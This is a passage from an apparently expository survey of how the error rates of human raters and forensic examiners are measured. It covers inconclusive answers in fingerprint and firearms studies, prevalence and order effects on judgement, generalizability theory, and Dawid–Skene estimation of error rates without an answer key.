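All these error rates depend on what researchers do with examiners who decline to decide. In the 2022 fingerprint test, examiners identified 62.6% of the matching pairs, excluded 4.2%, called 17.5% inconclusive and judged 15.8% to be of no value. Those four percentages give several different error rates:

| Treatment of "inconclusive" | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
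|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of all responses, including "no value" | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Counted as correct, "no value" left out | 4.2 / 84.3 = 5.0% | 0.2 / 82.9 = 0.2% |
| Left out, so that only definite conclusions count | 4.2 / 66.8 = 6.3% | 0.2 / 70.0 = 0.3% |
| Counted as an error, "no value" left out | 21.7 / 84.3 = 26% | 13.1 / 82.9 = 16% |

Most published rates count inconclusives as correct, or at least as not wrong. Khan and Carriquiry, drawing on an expert's trial testimony, report that a leading supplier of proficiency tests scored them as errors until about 1998. The supplier seems to have stopped partly because the error rates for firearms were so high.

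Ulery and colleagues call a conclusion an "error" only if it contradicts a known fact. Researchers know whether two prints came from the same finger, but there is no such fact about whether a smudge contains enough detail to decide. When the detail is insufficient, "inconclusive" is the right answer, and marking it wrong would reward guessing.

Critics reply that many of these pairs could be identified, because other examiners identified them correctly. In the 2011 study, 23% of all decisions on matching pairs were something other than an identification even though at least one other examiner had correctly identified the pair. This is a demanding comparison, since the one colleague in twenty who identified the pair may have been unusually skilled or simply bold. Only 4.8% of decisions missed an identification that most of the other examiners had made. The number of inconclusives that look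 like mistakes therefore depends on whether one compares examiners with the best of their colleagues or with the majority.

Counting every inconclusive answer as correct also gives a perfect score to an examiner who never reaches a conclusion. One examiner in the 2011 study made no false exclusions, but identified only 16% of the matching pairs and excluded only 5% of the non-matching ones. Ulery and colleagues call this examiner accurate but ineffective, and argue that an examiner who is often inconclusive "fails to serve justice".

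How inconclusive answers are counted matters even more for firearms. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, recalculated the results of a large study in which examiners decided whether the same gun had fired two bullets. Among examiners who were willing to rule out a gun because of fine marks on the bullet, the error rate for bullets from different guns was 0.8% if inconclusives counted as correct and 58% if they counted as errors.

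Leaving out inconclusives can be as misleading as counting them as correct. Other examiners in the study never ruled out a gun based on fine marks. Some laboratories may forbid it, as the FBI does unless the examiner has a gun of the same make and model available. When comparing samples from different guns, these examiners had an error rate of 0.4% with inconclusives counted as correct, but 100% with inconclusives left out, because their only definite conclusions were false identifications.

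Luby and Kadane propose a compromise based on who gives the inconclusive answers, and to what. Suppose a quarter of all the answers in a study are inconclusive. If two of eight examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the others never do, the examiners are responsible. If everyone answers "inconclusive" to the same one of four items, the item is responsible. Real studies lie in between, so Luby and Kadane calculate how much the inconclusive rate varies among examiners and how much it varies among items:

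share due to examiners = variance among examiners / (variance among examiners + variance among items)

They then count that share of the inconclusives as errors. For fingerprints in the 2011 study, the share was 6.5% on matching pairs and 15.5% on non-matching pairs. For the bullet examiners who were willing to rule out a gun, it was 53% and 74% respectively. Counting them as errors would raise the false negative rate for fingerprints from 7.5% to between 10% and 11%, but it would raise the false positive rate for those bullet examiners from 0.8% to about 43%.

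These adjusted rates are rough. Examiners saw different items, and a statistical model that allows for this changed some of the shares considerably. The method also can't detect a failing common to all examiners. If they all avoid deciding on a pair that careful study would resolve, the method attributes the indecision to the pair. But it shows that fingerprint examiners largely agree about which prints are too poor to judge, whereas much of the indecision about bullets depends on the examiner.

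This fits a signal detection account in which each examiner has one criterion for identification and another for exclusion, and answers "inconclusive" when the evidence falls between them. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences among fingerprint examiners to individual thresholds of this kind. Two examiners who discriminate equally well may then have very different error rates because one sets the two criteria further apart.

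How inconclusives should be treated depends on what the error rate is for. A court that hears an examiner declare a match or an exclusion needs to know how reliable definite conclusions are, so it should look at the rates that leave out inconclusives (6.3% and 0.3% in the 2022 test). A laboratory that wants to know how often its examiners fail to recognise a match needs the rate that counts inconclusives as errors (26%). Counting inconclusives as correct helps neither, because it lowers the error rate by adding answers that could not have been wrong. Luby and Kadane note that US guidance on medical tests in effect calculates the error rate both ways, with all inconclusives correct and with all of them wrong, and uses the results as lower and upper limits. Publishing the full counts would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

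### Who takes part, and who finishes

Khan and Carriquiry object that every black-box study they know of relied on examiners who chose to take part. People who volunteer for a test may be more confident or more careful than those who don't. Some studies also restricted who could volunteer. The large firearms study accepted only members of a particular professional association who worked in accredited public laboratories in the US. Khan and Carriquiry looked up 60 firearms experts who had been witnesses in court cases, and found that only 38% both belonged to the association and worked for a public employer. They concede that the 60 were not a representative sample either.

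Ulery and colleagues had already answered this objection. They couldn't draw a random sample of US fingerprint examiners because nobody has a complete list of them, so they opened the study to all practising examiners. Some took part because their employers required or encouraged it.

It is also unclear whether volunteers make fewer mistakes than other examiners. In the 2011 study, neither certification nor length of experience was significantly related to the false negative rate. The 72 examiners who returned for the retest had a higher false negative rate on the first test (8.8%) than those who didn't (6.4%). But everyone in both comparisons had agreed to take part once, so this is weak evidence about examiners who would never agree.

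Missing answers can also distort the measured error rate. Some examiners sign up and return nothing, and others do only part of the test. This has little effect if the missing answers would have been much like the rest. But suppose 90 careful examiners, with an error rate of 1%, each complete 100 comparisons, while 10 careless ones, with an error rate of 20%, each give up after 25. The study would find an error rate of 1.5%, whereas it would have found 2.9% if everyone had finished.

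Khan and Carriquiry found evidence of this pattern in a study of palm prints by Eldridge, De Donno and Champod (2021), *Testing the Accuracy and Reliability of Palmar Friction Ridge Comparisons*. Examiners who made disproportionately many errors also left disproportionately many items unanswered. On the items used to calculate the false positive rate, 44% of the examiners gave no answers, and the others left 37% of their items blank.

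A second paper by Khan and Carriquiry, *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (2023), tries to estimate how much the missing answers affect the error rates. Their models estimate the missing answers and the error rates together. One model assumes that right and wrong answers are equally likely to be missing, and another allows the likelihood to differ. They conclude that a reported error rate of 0.4% could really be at least 8.4%, or more than 28% if inconclusives also count as missing.

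These estimates depend heavily on the model because they fill in answers that nobody gave. If 44% of examiners supplied nothing and the rest left 37% blank, about 65% of the answers are missing. For the overall error rate to be 8.4% when the observed rate is 0.4%, roughly 13% of the missing answers would have to be wrong, over 30 times the observed rate. That is possible, but the data can't confirm it. Khan and Carriquiry say that their models don't solve the problem, and they ask researchers to release more information about examiners and items so that others can build better models.

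Missing answers matter much less in the 2022 fingerprint test, where examiners returned about 91% of the assigned responses. Even if the false positive rate among the missing responses had been ten times the observed rate, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.2% to just under 0.4%.

### Tests and real cases

Examiners in these studies know they are being tested. This may make them more careful than usual, or less careful because nobody will go to prison based on their answers. They may also answer "inconclusive" more freely because no detective is waiting for a result. A 2025 letter to a forensic science journal states the objection in its title, *Black-box studies do not reflect decisions and errors in casework*.

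Defenders often point out that the studies are double-blind, meaning that examiners don't know the right answers and the researchers who analyse the results don't know who gave them. But the examiners still know that they are being tested. Ulery and colleagues agree that ideally they wouldn't, but explain that slipping false cases into a laboratory's work is difficult when examiners handle physical evidence and must document everyone who has touched it. The researchers asked them to work as diligently as they would on a real case, and promised them anonymity. Those measures may help, but the studies can't measure how the same people behave when they believe that a case is real.

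The tests also leave out parts of real casework. Examiners received no information about a suspect that might have biased them, which could make the measured error rates too low. On the other hand, laboratories normally have a second examiner verify an identification, and the tests did not. Ulery and colleagues argue that blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know what the first concluded, would have caught all six false identifications in their study, but many laboratories don't verify identifications blind.

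The choice of items can also raise or lower the error rate. According to the National Institute of Justice, the fingerprint researchers deliberately included difficult pairs so that their error rates would be an upper limit for real casework. The handwriting researchers also removed non-matching samples that they considered easy. For the large firearms study, *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021), researchers chose guns and ammunition that tend to leave ambiguous marks.

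Even in a study of difficult items, the error rate for some kinds of item can be higher than the average. In the 2011 fingerprint study, four of the five latent prints that led to false identifications came from galvanised metal, although only 18% of the latent prints in non-matching pairs did. A laboratory that often handles prints from such surfaces might do worse than the study's average. The large firearms study used a single brand of ammunition. Bullets from crime scenes are often damaged, but Hicklin, Parks and colleagues report in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (2024) that no earlier study had measured accuracy on damaged bullets.

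For firearms, some statisticians think the problems are too serious for the published error rates to be useful. In *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) searched for all such studies and assessed their design and statistical analysis. They found flaws in every one and concluded that the studies can't establish whether firearm comparison is valid. This means that the low error rates prosecutors quote in court lack adequate support, but it doesn't show that examiners are usually wrong.

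Chin, Growns and colleagues, in *Towards cumulative forensic science*, respond that one could take the critique to mean that certain flaws make a study almost worthless as evidence. Whether a flawed study is worthless depends on the claim it is used to support. A study of volunteers who skip many items can't supply an error rate for a whole profession, but it can still show that competent examiners make a particular kind of mistake, and which items lead them to make it.

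## Does a person have one error rate across tasks and settings?

When a border officer decides that a traveller's face matches a blurred passport photograph, her judgement is of several kinds at once: seeing, matching faces, matching unfamiliar faces, and matching unfamiliar faces with blurred photographs. People make mistakes at a different rate in each, so an estimate of how likely she is to be wrong depends on which rate is used. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, note that matching two photographs of someone you know is trivially easy. With unfamiliar faces, people are often right only 70–80% of the time.

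Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the officer's judgement more closely, but there is less data on it. If she got 80 of 400 test pairs wrong, her error rate for unfamiliar faces is 20%, with a rough 95% interval from 16% to 24%. If 20 of those pairs included a blurred photograph and she got eight of them wrong, her rate for blurred photographs is 40%, but the interval runs from 18% to 62%.

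### The generality problem

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in the theory of knowledge. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, one that mostly leads to true beliefs. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, object that this is incomplete until reliabilists specify which process to assess. In their example, Smith has good eyesight and knows the common trees. He looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple nearby. The chain of events behind his belief (the process "token") happened only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and the token belongs to countless types, such as seeing, or classifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, only some of which are reliable. Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to give defensible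 verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and to stay true to the spirit of reliabilism. They argue that no proposal meets all three requirements.

James Beebe (2004), in *The Generality Problem, Statistical Relevance and the Tri-Level Hypothesis*, offers a statistical reply. He starts with all the processes that solve the same problem as Smith's, using the same procedure and mental machinery, and divides them by any factor that affects how often the resulting beliefs are true, such as the lighting. The relevant type is the broadest class that includes Smith's process and that no such factor can divide further. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, object that this method either fails to settle on a class or keeps dividing until each class contains only true beliefs or only false ones. In the second case, calling a process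 reliable would just mean that the belief was true.

Someone who only wants to predict a rater's mistakes can divide the judgements by the factors that differ between the test and the intended use, ignoring any that barely change the error rate. They don't need to find the one correct class of judgements. Experiments are needed to determine which factors can be ignored.

### How stable is individual ability?

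If people differ in lasting ways, a rater's past results should at least help predict their future ones. Baker, Mondloch and colleagues (2026), in *A criterion-placement theory of face matching*, analysed two face-matching tests that 249 people took online, then repeated a week later with different pairs of faces. The first was a 20-pair version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, which uses photographs taken under controlled conditions. The second used 60 pairs of everyday photographs with varied lighting, hair and clothing. The correlations between the two sessions ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, where 1 would mean the first score predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean it didn't help.

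Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one score that the other predicts. The table also includes retests from *The Oxford Face Matching Test* and *UNSW Face Test*, and a comparison of adult and infant faces from *Unfamiliar face matching with photographs of infants and children*.

| Source | What the researchers correlated | People | Correlation | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
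| Baker and colleagues | Accuracy a week apart | 249 | 0.58–0.69 | 52–66% |
| *The Oxford Face Matching Test* | Scores on the Glasgow test on two days | 71 | 0.77 | 41% |
| *The Oxford Face Matching Test* | Scores on the Oxford test on two days | 71 | 0.75 | 44% |
| *UNSW Face Test* | Scores a week apart | 80 | 0.59 | 65% |
| *Unfamiliar face matching with photographs of infants and children* | d′ for adult faces and for infant faces | 93 | 0.35–0.40 | 84–88% |

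Some of the unexplained variance arises because the tests were short. The 20-pair Glasgow test had only ten matching pairs. If those pairs were equally hard, luck would account for about a third of the variance in people's scores on them, which roughly matches the instability seen on retest. On the 30 matching pairs of everyday photographs, luck would account for less than a quarter, but the scores were somewhat less stable than that implies, so the change of pairs or of day may also have mattered. The low correlations for infant faces are hard to interpret because people did little better than chance on those faces.

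People also differ consistently in their criterion, so someone who leans towards answering "same" on one test will probably lean that way on another. The correlation between a person's criteria on two tests was 0.59 among the 249 participants, and 0.55 among 299 students whom Baker and colleagues tested separately. A person's criterion on one test therefore leaves about two thirds of the variance in the other unexplained.

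These leanings make it hard to infer one of a rater's error rates from the other. On the four tests Baker and colleagues analysed, the correlation between accuracy on matching pairs and accuracy on non-matching pairs ranged from −0.05 to −0.42, so a low false negative rate is no evidence that a rater also has a low false positive rate. After the researchers adjusted for each person's criterion, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.61, and they conclude that a shared ability underlies both decisions. The adjustment probably produced part of this change, because they calculated the criterion from the same answers as the accuracies, which can create a positive correlation between two unrelated scores. When they used the criterion from the second session to adjust scores from the first, the correlations were only 0.18 and 0.12, and the lower one was not statistically significant. They attribute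 the drop to extra measurement noise and the change of pairs between sessions.

Isabel Gauthier, Jennifer Richler and colleagues have looked for a general ability to tell similar objects apart, one that extends beyond faces, which they call *o*. They usually measure it with invented objects so that experience gives nobody an advantage. According to Gronau, Smithson and Gauthier (2026), in *Object recognition ability predicts episodic location memory, enhanced by meaningfulness*, *o* measured with familiar objects such as birds and planes correlates perfectly with *o* measured with invented ones. This correlation is between underlying abilities, which researchers estimate by statistically removing noise and the peculiarities of each test.

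Individual tests predict each other much less well. *Object recognition ability predicts category learning with medical images* gives an expected correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4 between two tests with different objects and tasks, which leaves 84–91% of the variance unexplained. Combining the two scores gives a much better estimate of object recognition ability (*o*), which correlates at about 0.8 with an estimate from six tests. *Match me if you can* also provides some evidence, from experiments with faces, fingerprints, firearms and artificial prints, that people have a general ability to compare things side by side.

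Ability in a particular field also matters. *Using scene proximity judgments to study food-specific recognition ability* describes a study in which people with musical experience took several tests of reading musical notation. Their scores on these tests were still correlated after the researchers controlled for *o* and other general abilities. A test with invented objects would therefore not measure everything that makes someone good at reading music.

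Two tests can correlate perfectly even if people make more errors on one than on the other. The 249 participants got about 22% of the pairs wrong on the Glasgow test and 33% wrong on the everyday photographs. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* also cites evidence that performance drops dramatically with even slight changes in the angle of a face. A test can therefore identify which raters will do better on a new task and still give the wrong error rate for every rater.

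### Rare items

A rater's error rates also depend on how common the positive items are, even if the items are no harder to judge. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search cluttered displays for a target, somewhat as airport screeners search luggage. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

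Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses happened because people who kept answering "absent" pressed the key again just before noticing the target. They asked 20 young adults to look for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer. Without the option to correct, the miss rate rose from 10% when half the displays contained a tool to 31% when 2% did. With it, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10%, but the increase was not statistically significant. However, each group had only ten people, and later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage found that people still missed rare targets more often when they could correct themselves.

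Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, which kept the share of cancers at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory, knowing they were in a study, and missed 12%. The false positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

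These rates put the criterion at 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists demanded more evidence when cancers were rare. They put d′ at 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with only 50 clinic readings of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the area under radiologists' ROC curve, which also suggests a change in criterion rather than ability. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence, but Evans and colleagues explain that radiologists in a real screening clinic would have noticed at once if half the patients had cancer.

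*How one block of trials influences the next* describes the effect of rarity as largely, but not entirely, a shift in criterion. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people also stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Someone who stops before looking at the target has no evidence about it, so stopping early can also lower the rater's measured discriminability.

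A face-matching test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs can greatly underestimate the miss rate in passport checks, where impostors are rare. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of non-matching pairs when those made up half of all pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth.

The rarity of a particular type of target may matter even when targets in general are common. In a baggage-screening game that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. (Players may also have been less familiar with what the rarest items looked like.)

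### When categories widen

When positive cases become rare, people sometimes become more willing to give the positive answer, which signal detection theory describes as a laxer criterion. David Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people dots that ranged from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots became rare, people started calling purple dots blue. They also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous research proposals as unethical when unethical proposals became rare. Warning people about the effect, or paying them to resist it, did not remove it.

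Whether people become stricter or laxer seems to depend on what they know about the prevalence. If they learn after each answer whether they were right, they soon notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms, and they say "yes" less often. People can also become stricter if someone tells them that positives are rare, as Fleck and Mitroff told their participants. Without any such information, people have only their own answers to go by, and a long run of "no" could mean either that positives are rare or that they are being too strict.

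In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this explanation on 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, who tried to spot blast cells, often a sign of leukaemia, in images of white blood cells. Blast cells made up half the images at first and 20% later. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast after the change. Without feedback, neither group's criterion shifted reliably, so the widening that Levari and colleagues found did not clearly appear. Lyu and colleagues note that earlier results were also mixed for tasks with a clearer right answer than "is this blue?". Discriminability mostly stayed the same, although professionals who started without feedback did better when blast cells were rarer.

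The criterion also carried over from one block of trials to the next. For novices who started with feedback, blasts made up 20% of the cells by the end of that block. In the next block, which had no feedback, half the cells were blasts again, but these novices kept a strict criterion of about 0.9. With their d′ of about 0.7, that implies they missed roughly 70% of the blast cells. Novices who started without feedback had a criterion near zero, which implies they missed about 37%. The two groups had seen the same kind of images in the same proportions, but their recent experience differed.

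The professionals' criterion moved less than the novices', and Lyu and colleagues suggest that experience may have made it more stable. The professionals' greater ability to tell the cells apart would also explain the difference. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Landy's formula for the best criterion implies that a novice with a d′ of 0.7 should raise the criterion by about 2.0 when the share of blast cells falls from 50% to 20%, while a professional with a d′ of 1.6 should raise it by only about 0.9.

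### The previous item and the length of the session

A rater's answer can also depend on the previous item. Jason Fischer and David Whitney (2014), in *Serial dependence in visual perception*, asked people to reproduce the tilt of striped patterns. Their answers leaned towards the tilt of patterns they had seen in the previous few seconds. Psychologists disagree about whether the earlier pattern changes what people see or what they decide. Matthias Fritsche, Pim Mostert and Floris de Lange (2017), in *Opposite Effects of Recent History on Perception and Decision*, found that perception shifted away from the previous pattern while decisions shifted towards it.

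When raters answer yes or no, such a pull has the same effect as moving the criterion after every item. Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.68 has a criterion of −0.3 after seeing a matching pair of faces and 0.3 after a non-matching pair. The rater's hit rate is then 87% after a matching pair and 71% after a non-matching pair, and the false alarm rate is 29% and 13%. Over a shuffled test with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, these rates average 79% and 21%, which gives a d′ of 1.61. The measured ability is almost unaffected, but the rater is more than twice as likely to accept a non-matching pair if it follows a matching one.

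Long sessions affect both ability and criterion. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer moving round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, attribute such declines to a stricter criterion, poorer discrimination and more frequent lapses of attention. Practice can improve performance. The 71 people who took the Oxford test twice scored slightly higher the second time, 77.6% compared with 76.0%.

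Some mistakes depend little on the item being judged. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) discusses a task in which people look for a letter T among Ls and miss 5–10% of the clearly visible Ts. In an earlier study it cites, people who missed a target were generally no more likely than usual to miss it when they saw the same display again. Fingerprint examiners, however, were about ten times as likely to wrongly exclude a matching pair if they had wrongly excluded it before. Asking the same person to look again would therefore catch most of the missed letters but a smaller share of the false exclusions.

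### Separating the sources of variation

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, is a way to measure how much each of these influences matters. Suppose several raters score the same set of essays from 1 to 10, and all of them do so again on other days. The variance of a single score is the sum of seven parts:

σ²(score) = σ²(item) + σ²(rater) + σ²(occasion) + σ²(item × rater) + σ²(item × occasion) + σ²(rater × occasion) + σ²(remainder)

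The "rater" part is large if some raters are more lenient than others, and the "occasion" part is large if everyone is more lenient on some days. The parts with a "×" are interactions, such as an item × rater interaction, where one rater particularly dislikes an essay that the others think is good. The remainder includes lapses and random noise.

Researchers estimate the parts from a study in which every rater scores every item on more than one occasion. They can then calculate how much error would remain with a different number of raters or occasions. Averaging over n raters divides every part that involves raters by n, and averaging over m occasions divides every part that involves occasions by m. Parts that involve both, including the remainder, are divided by n × m. The first column of this invented example shows the variance of a single score, and the others show the variance of an average.

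| Part of the variance | 1 rater, 1 day | 5 raters, 1 day | 20 raters, 1 day | 5 raters, 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Rater | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Occasion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Item × rater | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Item × occasion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Rater × occasion | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Remainder | 1.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
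| Total error (all but item) | 4.00 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Item's share of all variance | 50% | 74% | 81% | 86% |

Going from one rater to five removes almost two thirds of the error. Going from five to twenty removes much less, because by then most of the error comes from the day, and adding raters who work on the same day doesn't reduce that part. Even an unlimited number of them would leave an error of 0.80. Five raters on each of four days give the same 20 scores per essay as twenty raters on one day, but with about a third less error.

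If every rater scores all the essays, a lenient rater or a lenient day raises every essay's score equally. Researchers who only want to rank the essays can then ignore the rater, occasion and rater × occasion parts of the error. With one rater on one day, the error would fall from 4.00 to 2.80.

The effects of prevalence and order can appear in any of these parts, depending on how the researchers arrange the work. If every rater gets a batch with few bad essays on Monday, they may all shift their criterion that day, and adding raters won't average out the shift. If everyone reads the essays in the same order, an essay that follows an excellent one may get a higher score from all of them. Giving each rater a different order turns this effect into variation between raters, which averaging reduces.

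If every rater gives long essays an extra point regardless of quality, the extra points count towards the 4.00 for items, as though they were real differences in quality. The estimates also cover only conditions the researchers varied. A study that used one set of instructions and the same share of bad essays throughout can't show how much the scores would change if either were different.

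## Can error rates be estimated when nobody knows the right answers?

Generalizability theory divides up the variation in raters' scores, but it can't show whether the scores are right. A test with known answers can, but such a test is often impossible to build. Courts can't stage crimes to test juries, and hospitals seldom operate on patients just to check a radiologist's reading of an X-ray.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates from how often raters agree. Agreement between two raters doesn't prove that either is right. But if a third rater often differs from two who usually agree, the third is probably the least accurate, unless the other two tend to make the same mistakes.

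### Three raters and no answer key

Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question about many items, and each is as likely to be wrong when the true answer is "yes" as when it is "no". Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, so that if one rater is wrong about an item, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Two raters with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong:

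agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can be rearranged as:

q₁₂ = 2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

If half the true answers are "yes", q is the correlation between the two raters' answers. The term 2p − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right.

| Pair | Agreement | q |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

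Multiplying q₁₂ by q₁₃ and dividing by q₂₃ cancels out everything to do with raters 2 and 3, which leaves (2p₁ − 1)². So:

2p₁ − 1 = √(q₁₂q₁₃ / q₂₃) = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8

Rater 1 is therefore right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't use the right answers, gives 80% for rater 2 and 70% for rater 3.

### Counting the unknowns

Most raters have different false positive and false negative rates, so there are more unknowns to estimate. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, work out when there is enough data. With R raters, the unknowns are the 2R error rates and the prevalence. The data are how often each combination of answers occurs, such as "yes, yes, no". There are 2ᴿ combinations, but their shares must add up to 1, so only 2ᴿ − 1 are free to vary.

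| Design | Unknowns | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one set of items | 3 | 1 |
| Two raters, one set | 5 | 3 |
| Three raters, one set | 7 | 7 |
| Four raters, one set | 9 | 15 |
| Two raters, two sets with different prevalence but the same error rates | 6 | 6 |

With two raters and one set of items, many different combinations of error rates fit the data equally well, and more items of the same kind won't narrow them down. Statisticians call such error rates "not identifiable". Three raters give just enough frequencies to estimate the error rates, but the method fails if one rater guesses at random, because two of the q values are then zero and the formula for another rater's accuracy divides zero by zero.

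Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough to estimate error rates if both judge two sets of items with different proportions of positives. Suppose 10% of the items in one set are positive and 50% in the other. A rater with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will call 18% of the first set positive and 50% of the second, a rise of 32 percentage points. A rater with 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity will go from 35% to 55%, a rise of 20 points. The rater with the larger rise separates positive from negative items better, and how often the raters agree within each set provides the remaining information needed to estimate their error rates.

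The method requires the two sets to differ in prevalence but have the same error rates. The second condition is doubtful for human raters, who tend to miss a larger share of positive items when such items are rare. Shuffling the sets together would stop raters from adjusting their criterion to each set, but the error rates could still differ if one set's items were harder.

### The Dawid–Skene method

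*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method for three or more raters. Dawid and Skene were interested in errors in patients' records, and in one of their examples five anaesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. The method allows any number of categories. Each rater has a table of how often they give each answer to items that truly belong to each category.

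Knowing the true categories would make it easy to calculate the raters' error rates, and knowing the error rates would make it easy to work out the probable categories. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they alternated between the two using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Make a first guess at each item's true category, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct, and calculate the prevalence of each category and each rater's error rates.
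3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each item fractionally according to its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem. The probability that an item belongs to a category is proportional to the category's prevalence multiplied by each rater's probability of giving the answer they gave if the item does belong to it (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020, *Statistical Models of Repeated Categorical Ratings*). An accurate rater's answer therefore counts for more than a careless rater's.

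Walter and Irwig fit the same kind of model to the judgements of three experienced readers. The readers had independently examined chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate, treating the majority as correct | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| False negative rate, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
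| False positive rate, treating the majority as correct | 1.4% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| False positive rate, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The model gives higher false negative rates because it allows for the majority being wrong. Reader 1 alone saw thickening on 23 of the X-rays, and a majority vote counts these as negative. But the readers rarely raise false alarms and often miss real thickening, so reader 1 could well be right about some of them. If the EM algorithm starts from the majority vote, it first gives each of these men about a 10% chance of having thickening. This chance rises to 27% by the time the estimates settle, so about six of the 23 count as cases that the other two readers missed.

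These estimates are imprecise despite the large number of X-rays, because only about 90 of the men had thickening, according to the model. Reader 1's false negative rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so a rough 95% interval runs from 1% to 46%.

Dawid and Skene describe the EM algorithm as "slow but sure". Each round fits the data at least as well as the one before, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Researchers therefore often run it from several starting points. Not every rater has to judge every item. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) shows how to estimate error rates from pairs of raters who have labelled some of the same items. The method requires that, for every category, at least one rater rarely gives that label to items from other categories.

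### Two opposite solutions

Taking a square root gives both a positive and a negative answer. In the first example, 2p₁ − 1 could be −0.8 instead of 0.8. The three raters would then be right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, but they would agree with each other just as often as if they were right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

The same problem, known as label switching, affects the Dawid–Skene method. The X-ray data fit equally well if 94.6% of the men had thickening and reader 1 missed 98.9% of it. Researchers rule this out by assuming that the raters are better than chance, though assuming it of just one rater is enough. Pullin and colleagues' software makes a weaker assumption. Its starting estimate is that each rater is right about 60% of the time, and this estimate carries the weight of about eight observations.

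A rater is better than chance if its false positive rate and false negative rate add up to less than 1, as Zhang and Martinez (2025) state in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. In other words, the rater must say "yes" to positive items more often than to negative ones, so one of its error rates can be above 50%. The smallest language model they tested accepted 79% of incorrect answers as correct, but it met this condition because it accepted 88% of the correct ones.

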